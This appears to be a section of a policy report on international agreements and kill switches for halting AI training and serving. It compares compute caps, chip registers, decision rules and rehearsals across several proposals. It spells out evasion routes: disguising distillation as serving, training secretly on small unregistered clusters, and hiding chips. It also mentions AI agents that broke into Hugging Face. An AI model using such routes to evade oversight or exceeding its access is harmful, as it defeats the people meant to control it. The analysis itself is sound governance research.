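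The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, which they fear could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. Their draft is meant to prevent dangerous training, but an agreement to withdraw a capability would need many of the same provisions.

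### What the draft limits

Under the draft, no country may allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Owners must register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility.

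Scher and colleagues chose a cap of 16 chips so that an unregistered cluster couldn't do much training. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so an owner could break the limit without registering any chips.

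Distillation needs even less. The table compares the draft's limits with the earlier example of a student with 32 billion weights.

| Part of the work | FLOP | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student once | 7.7 × 10^20 | No report needed |
| Training students in ten rounds | 7.7 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| Producing the data for one round | 5.1 × 10^22 | Needs approval, if it counts |
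| Ten rounds, including the data | 5.2 × 10^23 | Banned, if it counts as one run |

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. It is unclear whether producing the training data counts as part of the run. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts plainly do. But a developer who distils from saved traces may have produced them months earlier during ordinary serving, or bought them from a data vendor.

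Negotiators could close part of this gap by counting the compute that produced the training data. One round would then need approval, and two together would slightly exceed the post-training limit. Inspectors would still have to trace data that came from somebody else's chips. On 16 unregistered H100s, producing the data would take about a year, but training the student would take 33 hours. So a developer who wanted to cheat would probably produce the data on registered chips, where the work would look like serving, and train the student in secret.

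The draft sets no limit on serving. Scher and colleagues write that controls on serving would be more invasive, and in August 2025 they doubted that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. That view has become less plausible since some of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and others broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control serving as well as training.

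### Which proposals reach serving

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Only two of those four cap the speed of computation as well as the total used in training: *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for two decades. A cap on speed would also restrict serving unless negotiators exempted it. The chip numbers below assume the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

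| Proposal | Training ban above | Post-training ban above | Cap on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | None, but some changes need a licence | 10^19 a second (10,000 H100s) |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | None | 10^20 a second (100,000 H100s) |

Even the lower speed cap would probably have allowed the Navier–Stokes run. If OpenAI's model used 100 billion weights for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the generation speed assumed for the distillation example, about 820 H100s could do that in 88 hours. This estimate excludes the compute used to process the text the agents read, and OpenAI may have used a much larger model. But ten times as many chips would still fall below both caps. *A Narrow Path* would, however,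 require a licence for a cluster of 820 H100s, because its licensing threshold is equivalent to about 100 H100s.

Three of these four proposals include emergency kill-switches, which would also stop serving. Only *A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah and colleagues would require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers. This would help an authority stop one user of a copied model without shutting down the whole site.

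### Finding the chips

Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a declared facility. But MIRI expects countries to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but a hundred H100s fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre shipping container. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. They could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to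 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 could run about 400 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The draft's memory limit would help with small clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and K3.1 Pro needs about 1,500 in the usual compressed format, so anyone who kept to the agreement would have to register the chips that ran it. The draft limits memory to stop people from splitting a secret training run among many small clusters, so this is a useful side effect. The limit wouldn't force registration of the chips that ran GLM-5.4, which needs only about 375 gigabytes. Sixteen unregistered H100s could run two copies, one on each server of eight.

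The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. Finding so few chips is close to hopeless. Scher and colleagues would slow the fall in required compute by banning research into better algorithms, including those for serving. They say such bans are normally a bad idea but see no alternative.

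Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a cluster. Governments would still have to decide which work to allow, and the method can't help with undeclared clusters. For hosted models, inspectors could start with the providers' usage records. Ansari notes that Anthropic's records count reasoning tokens separately.

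### Stolen and published weights

None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with protecting model weights or limiting their publication. This is surprising because three of the same authors wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which calls both measures essential to most plans. They judge that governments could limit publication without new technology, but that protecting weights from theft still needs significant work. They also list models that would run only on particular hardware as a possible safeguard. Stolen weights would then be useless to most thieves, but nobody has a working prototype.

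Developers would have to start holding back weights before a halt on training. If a worldwide halt had come when K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best hosted models in general ability, it would have frozen the gap at roughly that size. Cutting off hosted models at any later date would then have removed only about three months of progress, or perhaps six or seven in hacking. If developers had instead stopped publishing weights a year before the halt while hosted models kept improving, the gap would have been about 15 months.

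That year would be difficult to negotiate because Moonshot would have to stop publishing its models while its American competitors continued to sell access to theirs. Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible, but they don't offer a threshold.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Negotiators would find few legal models to copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, among others. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system or service. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

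Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can pause a training run that shows worrying results, and owners must power off chips if inspectors can't establish that their use is permitted. A large cyberattack by a permitted model would not by itself meet either condition. An agreement on serving would need triggers that officials can confirm within hours, such as agents operating outside their provider's control. Tests for dangerous abilities usually take too long.

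The draft's procedures are also slow for this purpose. A country has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself, by which time OpenAI's agents would have finished the Navier–Stokes proof. If the coalition's Executive Council then approves an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in.

The United States and China would be the council's first members, and it would act only by consensus, so either could block a cutoff, including one aimed at its own laboratories. The paper also describes mutual kill-switches, which would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft. The choice between these rules trades missed emergencies against false alarms. Suppose each government would independently want a cutoff in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms.

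| | Both must agree | Either can act |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in a real emergency | 64% | 96% |
| Cutoff in a false alarm | 1% | 19% |

The two governments' judgements would not be independent in practice. If one government valued the project that caused the danger, it might almost never agree, and a rule requiring consensus would fail when the other government needed it most.

Negotiators could adapt the draft's rule for changing compute limits. The head of the coalition's technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An adapted version could let either government order a cutoff for three days and require both to agree to extend it. A hostile government could still time those three days to do the most damage.

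### Rehearsals and restoring service

People often fail to use an available stop mechanism. Perez describes how a man's shirt caught in a Boston escalator in February 2026 and tightened around his throat. Passers-by failed to press the marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. Even trained airline pilots abandon only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon.

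Barnett and Scher recommend war games to work out how an off switch would operate. The MIRI draft doesn't require a rehearsal. A realistic rehearsal would shut down a registered site for an hour, after warning its users, and check whether the order reached the right person, whether any chips were missing from the register, and whether backup services took over.

Backups matter because stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives driving as an example of a task that another system must take over after a shutdown. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a sequence because an abrupt stop can release the gas they are trying to contain. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt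 critical infrastructure. An agreement could go further and require hospitals and power companies to keep a fallback that doesn't depend on AI.

Rules for restarting would make a cutoff easier to order, since officials would know that it need not last. In June, the US government restored Anthropic's models in stages but had to improvise the conditions. The MIRI draft has a better rule. It allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but a country that uses them must publicly identify its target and state what would make it stop. A cutoff order could include the same information. Perez warns that a sudden loss of power can destroy the records investigators need, so operators should copy the logs before a cutoff if there is time.

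### Would governments use it?

A cutoff is worth ordering if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × r × H > C

Officials should cut off service when the harm they expect to prevent exceeds the cost to everyone who loses service. Suppose the danger, if real, would cause $100 billion of harm if nobody acted, and a cutoff would prevent half of that harm at a cost of $5 billion. Officials should then act if the probability that the danger is real is above 10%. If attackers can switch to open-weight models, so that a cutoff would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the probability must be above 50%. As more hospitals and businesses come to depend on AI, the cost of a cutoff will rise, so officials will need stronger evidence.

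They will seldom have it at the start. If a real emergency happens once every ten years, and a monitoring system detects 90% of emergencies but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, it will produce about 3.7 false alarms a year, or 40 for every real emergency it detects. The probability p that an alarm is real is therefore only about 2.4%, far too low to justify the $5 billion cutoff.

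A milder response could still make sense. If suspending only the largest jobs cost $500 million and prevented the same half of the harm, officials should do it whenever p was above 1%. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest an off switch with several levels. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes a similar approach. Perez reports that it would require large developers to be able to suspend one pattern of use, end a customer's access, stop serving or shut the system down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order these steps after a defined incident.

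A country that cuts first also gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't follow. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute. If it switched that off, China would have more than half of what was still running. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in American development alone would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months.

A simultaneous cutoff would avoid most of this disadvantage. It would be one of the easier promises to verify at declared sites, using the power checks that Scher and Thiergart describe, but each side would still worry about the other's hidden sites.

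A switch may also drive people away from systems that have one. adakonig argues that officials' power over hosted models therefore shrinks each time they use it. The June traffic figures give this little support, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Companies that expected several such orders a year would have a much stronger reason to keep a downloaded model ready.

The MIRI draft would let only coalition members own or buy AI chips, and only under supervision. Access to chips might keep governments in the agreement, but only limits on publishing weights would give companies a reason to prefer a hosted model to a downloaded one.

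### Whether to build it anyway

Barnett and Scher argue that people who see no need for a halt today should still want the ability to order one, because the infrastructure takes years to build and would also help against terrorism and other misuse. Perez reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence is near. Perez argues that complex, tightly connected systems eventually fail, so lawmakers should create the power to stop them before it is needed.

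Perez also had two AI models classify about 1,200 reported incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases the system could have been stopped but wasn't, and in 506 of those the legal authority to stop it was missing. The figure of 506 depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. In cases involving agents or physical harm, the technical means to stop the system were usually missing.

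The same infrastructure would give governments a lot of power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* acknowledges that international authority would expand significantly, and the draft agreement would have officials monitor where some researchers work. Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives on four risks. They rate the plan's risk of permanent bad government, which includes authoritarian rule, as medium and its other three risks as low.

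Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous, because whoever built superintelligence first could gain unrivalled power. This will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others could reasonably object that the power to monitor every large computer is a certain drawback with only a speculative benefit. Requiring several governments to approve a cutoff would reduce the risk of abuse by any one of them, but would do little to protect people whom they all wanted to silence.

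adakonig's objection that an off switch "grips only what obeys" is a weak argument against building one for hosted models. Barnett and Scher suggest that a first version could operate only within the United States. The most capable hosted models belong to American companies, so even a domestic switch could withdraw the abilities that no copied model has yet matched. The AI Kill Switch Act would create much of that power without a treaty, a chip register or China's consent.
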